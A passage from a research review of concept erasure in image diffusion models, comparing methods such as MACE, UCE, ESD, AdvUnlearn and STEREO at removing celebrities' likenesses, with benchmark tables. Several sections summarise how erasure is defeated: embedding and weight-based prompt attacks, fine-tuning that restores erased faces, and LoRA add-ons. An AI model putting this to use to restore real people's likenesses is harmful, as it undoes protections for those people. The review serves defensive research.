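| Sun and colleagues | 100 | 97.51% | MACE | 8.02% | 91.60% | 91.79 |
| | | | SPEED | 5.21% | 92.67% | 93.72 |
| | | | OCE | 3.44% | 94.42% | 95.48 |
| Gong and colleagues | 50 | 90.12% | MACE | 3.11% | 78.57% | 86.77 |
| | | | SPEED | 4.26% | 81.16% | 87.85 |
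| | | | GRACE | 3.29% | 83.02% | 89.34 |

MACE's main result holds up well. In all four tests, it reduced recognition of the erased celebrities to 8% or less, while recognition of the celebrities meant to be kept fell by 6 to 12 points. SPEED did less damage than MACE in all three tests that included both. The other differences are hard to interpret. Comparing OCE's 94.42% with MACE's original 84.56% overstates OCE's advantage, because the unedited model also scored higher in Sun and colleagues' test. Within that test, OCE lost about 3 points and MACE lost 6, which is a fairer comparison.

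The retests of UCE are a stronger reason for caution because their results differ so much. With 100 names erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Li and colleagues found that the classifier recognised none of the targets but only 20.92% of the retained people, so UCE had badly damaged the model. Sun and colleagues found that 58.67% of the targets and 76.79% of the retained people were still recognised. The most likely explanation is that the two groups gave different weights to erasing and preserving. Every group also found that its own method had the best combined score, so an independent comparison would be more useful than another row in this table.

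Reported running times for MACE also differ. Gong and colleagues' figures put it at about 16 minutes per name, which would be 26 hours for 100 names. Li's and Sun's groups each measured about half an hour for the whole list.

### Newer image models and video

All of these celebrity scores come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, which date from 2022. Tests of the later methods on newer models mostly covered other concepts. Li and colleagues show sample pictures from SDXL, where they turned Superman into Batman, and from Stable Diffusion 3. Gong and colleagues report scores for SDXL and a version of FLUX, but only for suppressing nudity. Sun and colleagues erased one celebrity, Elon Musk, from FLUX.1 dev, but they show only pictures and give no recognition rate. None of them reports a 100-celebrity test on FLUX. The papers on MACE and its three successors report experiments only on image models,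 so they include no celebrity scores for video.

The old results may not carry over to newer models, which work differently. FLUX lacks the separate cross-attention layers that MACE and UCE edit, so Sun and colleagues had to change certain embedding layers instead. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 also use flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction of travel from noise to image, so developers have to rewrite losses such as ESD's. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes one adaptation, which combines ESD's negative guidance with a penalty on attention to the target's name. Autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece in sequence, suit these methods even less. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) rules out MACE for them because its LoRA training depends on a diffusion model's denoising steps.

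The need for name erasure may also differ between models, as FLUX's poor likeness of Casey Wilson suggests. If a newer model can draw fewer celebrities from their names, a low recognition rate would not by itself show that erasure had worked. An experimenter would have to establish whom the model could draw before erasure, as Lu and colleagues did for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

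## How five erasure methods fared on 50 celebrities

In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested only other people's methods, unlike the groups in the last section, which each tested their own. They ran Concept Ablation, ESD, UCE, MACE and Forget-Me-Not through a benchmark that covers objects, art styles, logos, unsafe content and celebrities. They erased one celebrity at a time, so each celebrity score is an average over 50 separate edits. Erasing one name is much easier than removing 100 from a single model, but it is closer to what a developer faces when one person asks to be left out.

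### People, prompts and classifier

Wei and colleagues started with the 2,300 people in the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, the classifier used in the MACE experiments. They sampled 300 at random, dropped those Stable Diffusion couldn't draw reliably, and chose 50 by hand to balance gender and ethnicity. The list has 27 men and 23 women, including Adele, Barack Obama, Shahrukh Khan and Kim Jong Un. White people are still the largest of its eight ethnic groups.

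The benchmark used four kinds of prompt for each erased person. The simplest was "a photo of" followed by the name. Ten others joined the name to another word, as in "confidentTaylorSwift". The last two kinds described the person without using the name. ChatGPT wrote five one-sentence descriptions of each person, based on their traits, career or cultural impact, and then expanded each into a longer one. For objects, the benchmark also includes prompts made of synonyms and nicknames. Wei and colleagues omitted these for celebrities because proper names lack synonyms, although many celebrities have nicknames.

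To measure retention, they prompted each edited model for images of 15 other celebrities picked at random and of the five that ChatGPT listed as most similar to the target. Some of ChatGPT's matches were loose, such as the martial-arts star Jackie Chan for the comedian Aziz Ansari. Each prompt produced 30 images, so the plain-name prompt alone produced 1,500 per method across the 50 celebrities.

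GIPHY (2019), a search service for animated images, built the classifier to label celebrities in its library. One network finds the faces and another matches each face to a name. The company advertised 98% accuracy, but its more detailed figure is 98% precision at 75% coverage. The classifier was nearly always right on the three-quarters of cases where its confidence was high enough for it to give a name. That is a sensible compromise for a search engine, but an erasure test counts a face that the classifier can't name as a success.

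An image with no face at all also counts as a successful erasure. *TEA* (2026), which presents a newer erasure method, points this out and reports that at least 96.8% of its own images still contained a face. Wei and colleagues give no such figure. They checked their object classifier against human labels and found that average agreement fell from 0.97 on ordinary images to 0.68 on images from edited models, but they describe no similar check for faces.

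### Results by name

The "target absent" columns give the percentage of images in which the classifier did not find the erased person. The last two columns give the percentage in which it recognised the other celebrity named in the prompt. Forget-Me-Not uses a different base model from the other methods.

| Model | Target absent: name | Target absent: short description | Target absent: long description | Random people retained | Similar people retained |
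|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 10.3 | 96.0 | 92.5 | 78.7 | 82.2 |
| Concept Ablation | 71.0 | 90.7 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 87.2 |
| ESD | 96.8 | 99.2 | 97.9 | 78.1 | 68.6 |
| UCE | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 86.6 | 81.4 |
| MACE | 97.3 | 97.9 | 97.6 | 89.9 | 89.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 9.5 | 92.9 | 90.1 | 81.7 | 84.4 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 22.0 | 85.7 | 86.1 | 69.8 | 67.5 |

UCE, MACE and ESD almost eliminated the named person. Out of 1,500 images, the classifier still recognised the target in about 5 from UCE, 40 from MACE and 48 from ESD. Joining the name to another word made little difference to any of the three. Concept Ablation left the target recognisable in 29% of images, and Forget-Me-Not in 78%.

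UCE did much worse on long lists of names, but it is the quickest method and may be good enough for a developer who receives only an occasional request.

Of the three effective methods, ESD did the most damage to other people's likenesses, especially those of similar people, whom it retained in only 68.6% of images. MACE retained similar and random people at nearly the same rate. Wei and colleagues conclude that ESD, UCE and MACE, which redirect the name to a substitute, are better than the other two methods at both erasing and retaining. With celebrities, this holds only for erasing, because Concept Ablation retained more people than either ESD or UCE.

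They also conclude that most methods preserve image quality, since FID generally stayed level or improved, with ESD's improving from 130 to 84. But they compared the celebrity images with 40,504 photographs of everyday scenes, so a model could improve its score by drawing fewer portraits. ESD's images often lacked faces in the MACE experiments, so its low FID is weak evidence that it preserves quality.

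### Why the descriptions revealed so little

The benchmark's main finding is that erased concepts come back when a prompt describes them. After MACE erased an object, 98.6% of images were free of it when the prompt used its name, but only 70.5% were when the prompt was a long description. MACE's celebrity scores don't drop this way, which might suggest that it erased people more deeply than objects.

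The unmodified model's results rule out that reading. Before any erasure, Stable Diffusion 1.4 failed to produce the right person in 96.0% of images from short descriptions and 92.5% from long ones, so there was almost nothing to remove. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion, but they state the finding in the abstract without the exception.

The descriptions were clear enough that four native English speakers, given five names to choose from, picked the right celebrity 93% of the time. But the text is often more about someone's career or personality than their face. The long description of Ansari, for example, dwells on his humour and how he listens to people. A reader can work out who this is and then remember what he looks like, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 apparently couldn't link such descriptions to the person.

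From long descriptions, the original model drew the right person in 7.5% of images, compared with 2.4% after MACE, 2.1% after ESD and 0.3% after UCE. Removing the name may therefore also have weakened the already weak connection between the description and the face. But with short descriptions, Concept Ablation raised the rate from 4.0% to 9.3%. Forget-Me-Not doubled its base model's rate, from 7.1% to 14.3%. Wei and colleagues don't discuss these increases.

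Other image models do respond to descriptions of celebrities. In *Position*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried about 300 such descriptions on six models, ranging from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and used a face recogniser to compare the results with real photographs. The models were more likely to produce likenesses of more famous people. A user with access only to a text box could get Michael Jackson's likeness by describing his career, although systems that filter names would reject a prompt that named him.

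Yang and colleagues did not test erasure, and Wei and colleagues tested it only on models from 2022. Neither benchmark therefore shows whether erasing a name would protect someone in a newer model that can identify a person from a description. It may not, because all five methods start from the name, and a description may still produce the face without using anything the edit changed. A fair test would first collect descriptions that make the unmodified model draw the right person, then count how many still work after erasure.

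### An odd baseline

Three of the methods appear to have made Stable Diffusion better at drawing other celebrities. The original model produced a recognisable likeness of random celebrities in 78.7% of images, compared with 86.6% after UCE, 89.6% after Concept Ablation and 89.9% after MACE. It is unclear why erasing one person would improve likenesses of another, and MACE made the model worse at drawing retained people in all four of the earlier tests with long lists. Wei and colleagues do not explain the improvement.

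Differences in software may partly explain the scores. Each method came with its own code for generating images, and Concept Ablation's code used more denoising steps, which roughly doubled the computation per image. Extra steps might make faces easier to recognise, but they can't explain why MACE had the highest score, since it needed no more computation than the original model.

A simpler possibility is that the baseline is too low. When Wei and colleagues asked the unmodified model for the 50 targets by name, it succeeded in 89.7% of images. They appear to have drawn the retained people from the same list and used the same wording, so the model should have scored about 90% on them too. The two figures differ by 11 percentage points for celebrities, but by no more than one point for objects, art styles and logos. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a similar gap of 9 points for celebrities.

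If 89.7% is the right baseline, Concept Ablation and MACE did no measurable harm to random people, while UCE lowered their score by about 3 points and ESD by nearly 12. ESD's loss on similar people would be 21 points instead of 14. This is a conjecture from the published numbers, but it is easier to believe than an improvement. Shared code would remove some of the doubt, and *eval-unlearn* (2026) provides it by running different kinds of erasure method in one pipeline on a common base model.

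### Gender and ethnicity

Editing out a celebrity could also change how a model draws people in general. Wei and colleagues looked for this using neutral prompts, such as one for a person walking down a street with an umbrella. They compared the images with those from the same prompts with "man" or "woman" in place of "person", and calculated

bias = average[similarity(person, man) − similarity(person, woman)]

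A positive score means that the model's default person looks more like its men than its women. The ethnicity scores compare White people with Black and Asian people in the same way. For the celebrity edits, with CLIP measuring the similarity, the scores were:

| Model | Towards men | Towards White over Black | Towards White over Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
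| Concept Ablation | 0.006 | 0.039 | 0.028 |
| ESD | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| UCE | 0.002 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| MACE | 0.010 | 0.033 | 0.020 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.009 | 0.052 | 0.067 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.042 |

ESD and MACE roughly doubled the tilt towards men, while Concept Ablation increased the tilt towards White people. Forget-Me-Not reduced all three scores, though its base model started with more bias. According to the paper's text, ESD consistently amplified both gender and ethnic bias, but ESD's ethnicity scores here are lower than the original model's.

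The direction of the change also depends on the similarity measure. Wei and colleagues repeated the calculation with SSIM, which compares the visual structure of two images, not their meaning. On that measure, ESD slightly reduced the tilt towards men, from 0.051 to 0.047, and Concept Ablation reduced it to 0.015. MACE still increased it, to 0.057. Most of these changes are small, and the tables include no margins of error. Wei and colleagues warn that a small average can hide obvious changes in particular images. They suspect that longer training causes larger shifts, but on the CLIP measure, MACE moved the gender score more with 50 training updates than Concept Ablation did with 110.

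Wei and colleagues report retention only as an average over everyone, so we can't tell from these scores whether erasure does more harm to retained Black or Asian celebrities than to White ones. The balanced list would have been well suited to testing this.

### Time

Erasing one celebrity took 76 seconds with UCE, 91 with MACE, 371 with Forget-Me-Not, 531 with Concept Ablation and 798 with ESD. Erasure also slowed image generation. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 2.5 seconds per image, but it took 7.5 after MACE, 7.8 after ESD, 13.2 after Concept Ablation and 16.0 after UCE. With Forget-Me-Not, the time rose from 2.6 seconds to 5.0.

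The slower generation probably wouldn't matter much in practice. The models edited by ESD, UCE and MACE do the same amount of computation per image as the original, and Wei and colleagues attribute the delays to the code that came with each method. MACE's generation time varied from 4.3 seconds for logos to 19.2 for objects. A company could presumably load the edited weights into faster software.

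### A second benchmark with ten celebrities

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, covered fewer people but used far more prompts. They erased ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.5, again one at a time, and had a language model write about 10,000 prompts for each. The prompts resemble what users might type, such as a request for Ariana Grande in a wedding dress with a bouquet of roses. The researchers also translated 1,000 prompts per person into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. They used the same GIPHY classifier, so the results are fairly easy to compare.

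| Percentage of images with the target | Wei and colleagues, by name | Moon and colleagues, English | Moon and colleagues, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.7 | 62.8 | 68.6 |
| Concept Ablation | 29.0 | 2.2 | 12.8 |
| ESD | 3.2 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| UCE | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MACE | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

UCE and MACE did well in both benchmarks. Concept Ablation scored very differently in the two, probably because Moon and colleagues trained it on celebrities for 400 updates, against 110 in EMMA. Its poor result in EMMA therefore reflects the settings more than the method.

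Even the stronger version failed more often for some celebrities when prompts were translated. After Concept Ablation erased Taylor Swift, she appeared in 2.1% of images from English prompts but 44.4% from translated ones. For Tom Cruise, the rate rose from 0.5% to 37.5%. Their names are the same in all six languages, so the words around them must have caused the increase. Ariana Grande's rate stayed at 0.2% or below. A developer who checked only English prompts, or only the average, would miss these failures.

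The other methods also worked better on some people than on others. ESD left Leonardo DiCaprio recognisable in 21.2% of images and Lady Gaga in 3.7%. Receler, which trains a small add-on to do the erasing, removed most of the ten almost entirely but left Elon Musk recognisable in 5.8%. This variation matters to someone who has asked a developer to erase their face, because a method that works on most people may still fail on them.

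Moon and colleagues also tried one kind of adversarial prompt, which an attacker can prepare with a public text encoder and without access to the edited model. These prompts produced the celebrity in 43.7% of images from the original model, but in less than 5% of images on average with each of the seven methods they tested.

The benchmarks disagree most about collateral damage. For each target, Moon and colleagues generated ten images of each of the 100 entries in WordNet, a database of English words, that CLIP rated closest to the target, rather than choosing a list of other celebrities. After MACE erased Taylor Swift, the number of recognisable images out of 10 fell from 8 to 1 for Hillary Clinton and from 9 to 3 for Madonna. UCE left both counts unchanged. Ten images are too few to give precise rates, but a fall from 8 to 1 is unlikely to be due to chance.

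The averages show the same pattern, although two of the paper's tables give different figures for celebrities, apparently because one of them swaps the celebrity and art-style rows. Across the two tables, MACE lost between a third and a half of the original model's score, ESD lost between 45% and 58%, and UCE lost at most 23%. Selective Amnesia, which took 476 hours of computing per celebrity, erased almost every target but lost about four-fifths of the score for related words.

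MACE may look so much better in EMMA because of its list of protected celebrities. Both groups say they followed MACE's original settings, but neither says which names were on the list. If they used the list, famous people would do well in a test limited to famous people. An entry such as "rapper", which fell from 10 out of 10 images to 2 after the Swift edit, would have less protection.

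## Training erasure to withstand adversarial prompts

The methods in the last two sections mostly change how a model responds to a name. From 2023 on, researchers found that models edited this way could often still produce the target when the input avoided the name. The attack in Moon and colleagues' benchmark rarely worked, but it did not use the edited model's weights. An attacker who has those weights can do far better, because they can measure how close each attempt comes to the target.

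In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ESD to erase Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and the singer Adam Lambert from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested both kinds of attacker on 50 cases for each person. An attack succeeded only if the GIPHY classifier found a face and ranked the erased person first. Three attacks that work without the model's weights succeeded in at most 12% of cases, while two that use the weights to search for suitable text succeeded in 90% to 100%.

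An attacker who runs the model can also supply an embedding in place of a word. Most possible embeddings don't correspond to any word, so the attacker has many more options than with text, and no developer could list them all in advance.

### AdvUnlearn: erasing against an opponent

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, borrowed a defence from image classification called adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on inputs altered to fool it. Applied to erasure, it becomes a game between two players:

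min over weights, max over prompts: probability that the model produces the target

The inner step (max) searches for the prompt most likely to make the current model generate the target again. The outer step (min) changes the weights so that this prompt stops working. The two steps then repeat on the changed model.

Zhang and colleagues' method, AdvUnlearn, loosens this by giving each player its own loss. They tested no people, but for Bill Clinton the inner step would look for a prompt p, close to the original one, that minimises

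‖new(z, p) − old(z, "Bill Clinton")‖²

The inner step searches for an input p that makes the erased model behave as the original did when given Clinton's name. The outer step then applies ESD's loss to p instead of the name, which pushes the model away from what p produced.

Their first attempt damaged the model's other pictures, so they added a second term to the outer loss:

ESD loss for p + γ · average‖new(z, r) − old(z, r)‖²

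Here r is a prompt the model should still handle as it did before erasure, and γ is the weight given to this requirement. Zhang and colleagues used 243 such prompts, each asking for a photo of some class of object, and had a language model remove any related to the target. To erase a celebrity, a developer would presumably want other people's names on the list, since prompts about objects do little to directly preserve the model's ability to generate other faces.

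Zhang and colleagues developed the method on the task of erasing nudity. FID here compares the model's images with real photographs, so even the original model doesn't score zero.

| Version | Part trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Image network | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | Image network | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| The same, with retained prompts | Image network | 64.79% | 19.88 |
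| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

In the image network, the retained prompts restored most of the lost image quality but removed much of the protection against attacks. Training the text encoder worked better. ESD alone made the encoder very hard to attack but ruined the images. Adding the retained prompts restored most of the image quality, and attacks succeeded 21% of the time.

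The other tests covered Van Gogh's style and several kinds of object. The same attack, which uses the model's weights to search for text, succeeded against ESD on 36% of prompts for Van Gogh and 60% for churches. It succeeded against AdvUnlearn on 2% and 6%, respectively. Each object had only 50 prompts, so the 6% for churches is three prompts.

This protection takes much longer to train than ordinary erasure. Training took about 22 hours on one graphics card (1,000 rounds of 79 seconds each), compared with a minute or two for MACE. A quicker search in the inner step reduced this to between three and four hours, but the success rate of attacks seeking nudity rose to 29%.

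A developer can reuse the trained encoder in other models, though. Zhang and colleagues trained one for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then used it in version 1.5, where it cut attack success from 96% to 16%. In DreamShaper, a less similar model, attack success fell only from 90% to 61%.

AdvUnlearn is much weaker against attacks that supply an embedding. These attacks succeeded in 24% to 48% of cases across the six concepts Zhang and colleagues tested.

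### STEREO: finding the weaknesses first

Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues focused on this gap in *STEREO* (2024). They argue that earlier defences never search the embedding space thoroughly enough and that repeatedly patching the same model damages it, so their method separates finding weaknesses from erasing.

The first stage resembles AdvUnlearn's game. Srivatsan and colleagues erase the target with a version of ESD's objective, search for an embedding that brings it back, add that embedding to a collection, and repeat. By the end of this stage in their nudity test, the model's image quality had worsened, with FID rising from 14 to 50, and embedding attacks still succeeded 55% of the time. They discard this model and keep only the adversarial prompts it helped them find, each of which contains one of the new embeddings.

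In the second stage, they return to the original model and erase the target once. If we write Δ(p) for old(z, p) − old(z, blank), the change that a prompt makes to the noise estimate, the new model learns to match

old(z, blank) + Δ(anchor) − average of Δ(p₁), Δ(p₂), …

This leaves out a rescaling of part of each Δ. The prompts p₁, p₂ and so on come from the first stage, and subtracting their average pushes the model away from everything that brought the target back. An anchor is a sentence that places the target in an ordinary setting. In Srivatsan and colleagues' example, adding "parachute in the sky" and subtracting "parachute" leaves roughly the sky. They had GPT-4 write 200 anchors for each target. During training, the new model is given either the plain target prompt or one of the adversarial prompts, chosen at random, and learns the same response to all of them.

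The adversarial prompts and the anchors both matter. In the nudity test, embedding attacks succeeded 46% of the time when the second stage used no adversarial prompts, 8% with one and 4% with two. With two adversarial prompts but only one anchor, they succeeded 41% of the time. With the same adversarial prompts but ESD's objective, the attack success rate was 36% and the pictures were much worse. With Concept Ablation's objective, the rate was 86%.

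The only test here of STEREO on people comes from Xiang and colleagues, who ran the same five text attacks on the same three celebrities. All five failed every time against STEREO, although the two strongest had succeeded at least 90% of the time against ESD. They didn't try embedding attacks on the celebrities.

Srivatsan and colleagues tested only nudity, Van Gogh's style and objects, with these success rates:

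| Model | Nudity, text attack using the weights | Nudity, embedding attack | Van Gogh, embedding attack | Tench (a fish), embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.27% | 94.73% | 68.00% | 97.20% |
| MACE | 41.93% | 66.31% | 54.60% | 96.20% |
| AdvUnlearn | 3.40% | 66.31% | 51.80% | 91.00% |
| STEREO | 4.21% | 4.21% | 17.00% | 9.78% |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO resist text attacks about equally well, but only STEREO holds up well against embedding attacks. In Srivatsan and colleagues' test, the embedding attack on tench succeeded against AdvUnlearn 91% of the time, compared with 24% in Zhang and colleagues' AdvUnlearn paper. Srivatsan and colleagues generated 500 images from one simple prompt, while Zhang and colleagues used a set of varied prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

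STEREO may do well because its first stage searches for embeddings in much the same way as the attack used to test it, although Srivatsan and colleagues used different pictures for training and testing. In Xiang and colleagues' retest, embedding attacks on STEREO succeeded 2% of the time for tench, 4% for Van Gogh and 17% for nudity. The strongest text attack on nudity reached 25%, well above the 4% in the table. STEREO's advantage therefore mostly held up in an outside test, but its protection against nudity looks less complete.

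Srivatsan and colleagues warn that STEREO may struggle to erase several concepts at once, and that its repeated searches make it slower than direct editing. This is an obstacle for a company with a list of names to erase, and STEREO has no result comparable to MACE's erasure of 100 celebrities. *SuMa* (2025), which presents a competing method, confirms that STEREO resists the embedding attack but finds that image quality suffers.

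### Whether the face is gone

Even a perfect score against adversarial prompts would only show suppression, in Bogen and colleagues' sense. One way to test whether the face is still in the weights is to train the model a little more and see whether it generates the face again.

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) erased ten kinds of object and five painters' styles, but no people, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD or UCE. They then briefly fine-tuned each erased model, either with DreamBooth on pictures of the target or by reversing ESD's own training to strengthen the concept. Both methods require access to the weights. They used an ordinary image classifier to check how many of the generated pictures showed the object.

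| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After reversed ESD training | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.88% | 0.48% | 76.68% | 46.98% |
| UCE | 74.88% | 11.24% | 48.80% | 58.25% |

Each timed run took less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics card, but Liu and Zhang timed only the cassette player, which the classifier recognised in 7% of the original model's pictures. The averages also obscure some odd results. For example, UCE barely erased golf balls, which remained recognisable in 68.5% of pictures, and DreamBooth then reduced this to 15%.

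Liu and Zhang conclude that the concepts were dormant. The reversed training fits this conclusion well, since it brought ESD's objects back to almost exactly their original level. The DreamBooth results are weaker evidence because DreamBooth is designed to teach models new concepts, so a model that had lost the concept of a church could learn it again from new pictures. The results for styles suggest that some new learning did happen. On a measure of similarity to each painter's style, the original model averaged 0.22 and the ESD-erased model 0.09, but DreamBooth raised the score to 0.67, three times the original and more than simple recovery can explain. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could give the same fine-tuning to a model that never knew the concept and compare how quickly it and the erased model learn.

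Another approach is to fine-tune the model on pictures that don't show the target. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased the 100 celebrities from the MACE experiments, using seven methods in turn, and then fine-tuned each model on randomly chosen pictures of other celebrities. They wanted to imitate a developer who erases some names and later updates the model for unrelated reasons.

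| Method | Erased celebrities recognised before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on other celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |

SDD works much like ESD, while SalUn and SHS first find the weights most involved in the concept and then retrain those. The classifier detected none of the erased celebrities in EraseDiff's pictures before fine-tuning, but more than two-thirds of the pictures showed the right person afterward. ESD's celebrities came back almost completely. The fine-tuning pictures contained none of these people, so their faces must have come from what was left in the weights. This is much better evidence than the DreamBooth results, and it concerns faces.

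MACE's 4.2% recognition rate before fine-tuning is close to Lu and colleagues' own figure, so the erasure replicates, but it doesn't last through fine-tuning. Jennifer Aniston, for example, reappeared in response to a user-style prompt for a portrait of her. MACE worked better on objects, where recognition stayed at about 4% after fine-tuning. However, the researchers erased only three objects in that test, and they identify the number of concepts erased together as one factor in how strongly they return.

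UCE is the exception. Its edit may be harder to undo by accident, or it may have damaged the model so badly that little was left to recover, as it did in Li and colleagues' test with 100 names. Suriyakumar and colleagues say they focused on settings where the model remained useful, which makes the second explanation less likely. However, Liu and Zhang restored many of the objects UCE had erased when they retrained the model on the target itself.

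To explain the effect, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a simplified linear model. They proved that some of the erased concept must return if fine-tuning moves the model's weights in directions that overlap at all with those that erasure suppressed. Fine-tuning on pictures of other celebrities probably causes a good deal of overlap, since these pictures also teach the model to connect a name with a face. A developer could counter this by repeating the erasure and testing again after every update, which would take little time with a fast method.

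They also noticed that a model sometimes produced an erased object, such as a car, when the prompt asked for a different one, such as an aeroplane. They measured this only for objects. If it also happened with people, someone's face could return in pictures even when nobody had typed their name.

Neither group tested AdvUnlearn or STEREO, so their results don't show whether adversarial training slows relearning. Some evidence suggests that the model retains the face after such training. Xiang and colleagues started from existing pictures of the three celebrities and, using a method that bypasses text, got STEREO-erased models to reproduce their identities in 46% to 94% of cases.

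### Models that anyone can retrain

The value of adversarial training depends on who holds the weights. If a company runs the model on its own servers, users can only enter prompts, and the attacks available to them succeeded at most 12% of the time even against plain ESD. Adversarial training is still worthwhile if copies of the model are public, because someone could use a copy's weights to find a prompt that works, and anyone could then paste it into the company's service.

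The developer has much less control over an open-weight model. AdvUnlearn's protection is entirely in the text encoder, which can easily be moved between models, so a user can also put the original encoder back. STEREO edits the image network, which makes the change harder to remove, but a user can still retrain that network. If the developer released an unedited version first, users can keep using it. Erasure therefore only helps in an open model if the developer does it before the first release, and even then it mainly stops people who make no effort to get around it.

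Many users can restore an erased person with little effort. Liu and Zhang describe a paradox in which one branch of research removes concepts from models while another, personalisation, gives users the tools to put them in. The tools that let someone teach a model to draw their own dog also work for an erased actor. With LoRA, only one person has to do the training. They can share the result as an add-on that supplies the actor's face, so erasing the actor's name from the base model makes little difference to anyone who uses it.

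Erasure doesn't protect people the model never learned to depict, because an add-on can supply their faces too. Sites that host add-ons are better placed to act than the model's developer, since they can refuse any made to reproduce a real person. But this has no effect on add-ons that people train at home or share privately.

Some researchers have tried to make models resist retraining. Kim and Qi describe IMMA, a method that alters a model's weights before release so that unauthorised fine-tuning works poorly. It defends against fine-tuning in advance, as AdvUnlearn does against adversarial prompts. This defence is the right goal for open models, and it could in principle protect someone whose face the model has never learned.

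For likenesses, though, it is hard to block some training runs and allow others, because fine-tuning a model on a few photographs of Bill Clinton is much the same task as fine-tuning it on a few photographs that a user has taken of himself. Blocking both would take away one of the main reasons people download these models. To block only Clinton, the developer would have to know in advance whom to protect, which again leaves out most private people.

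Resistance to relearning also offers only limited protection on its own. Even if a developer removed Clinton so thoroughly that his face was no easier for the model to learn than a stranger's, a user could still teach the model his face with DreamBooth, as they could with any stranger's.

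## How erasing one concept damages similar ones

Adversarial training makes erasure harder to get around, but it can also damage the model's pictures of other people. To block every way of generating Bill Clinton's face, a developer has to change how the model responds to prompts that don't mention him, including some that ask for someone else. Most research on this problem uses animals, buildings and art styles, partly because classifiers and benchmarks for objects are further developed.

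### The pattern across related concepts

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) tested five erasure methods on EraseBench, their benchmark of more than 100 concepts. They erased a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then prompted the model for related ones. For example, they asked for tigers after erasing "cat" and for the moon after erasing "sun". CLIP classified the pictures, and the table gives the percentage it recognised.

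| Method | Erased object | Similar objects | Similar artists | Common pairs, such as sun and moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |

UCE did the least damage but often failed to erase the object. Receler and AdvUnlearn, which both train against adversarial prompts, erased objects most thoroughly and did the most harm to similar artists. AdvUnlearn's retained prompts were captions of everyday scenes, which probably gave artists little protection. The last column suggests damage can also spread between things that people often mention together, even if they look different.

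### Measuring overlap

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue that some of this damage is unavoidable. For each prompt, they record the output of one cross-attention layer halfway through denoising and average it over the whole picture. They treat the resulting list of numbers, called an activation, as a point in space. The points for prompts that make the model draw a horse form a cloud, and the cloud for ponies lies close by.

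The overlap coefficient, κ, is the share of the target's cloud that other concepts also occupy:

κ = volume(target's region ∩ all other regions) / volume(target's region)

Wang and colleagues first widen every region by a margin, ρ, because individual points have no volume. The value of κ is 0 when the target shares none of its region and 1 when it shares all of it.

Nobody can compute these volumes directly, so the paper estimates κ from 50 prompts per concept. A horse point counts as covered if a point from a neighbouring concept is no further from it than two horse points typically are from each other, and the estimate of κ is the share of horse points that are covered. Mares alone cover 78% of the horse points. Adding ponies raises this to 81%, and five more neighbours, including donkeys and zebras, add nothing, so κ is 0.81. Castles have six neighbours, such as fortresses and palaces,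 but each covers just 5% to 12% of the castle points, and κ is 0.27. Dogs have the highest κ of the five main targets, at 0.89.

The edited model's leak rate, ε, is the highest probability that any prompt will produce the target. The preservation error, γ, is an upper limit on the average distance the edit moves the activations of prompts for other concepts. A perfect edit would have ε = 0 and γ = 0.

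### Why overlap forces an edit to disturb other concepts

If a prompt always produced a horse before the edit and may do so with probability at most ε afterwards, the edit must lower the probability of a horse by at least 1 − ε.

Wang and colleagues assume that the model is smooth, meaning that if an activation moves by one unit, the probability of a horse changes by at most some constant L. The edit must therefore move this prompt's activation by at least

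(1 − ε) / L

Some prompts for ponies and donkeys have activations in the same region, and the edit has to move those too. If they make up a share κ of all the prompts for other concepts, the average movement is at least κ times that distance, even if the edit leaves every other prompt alone. This gives the bound:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

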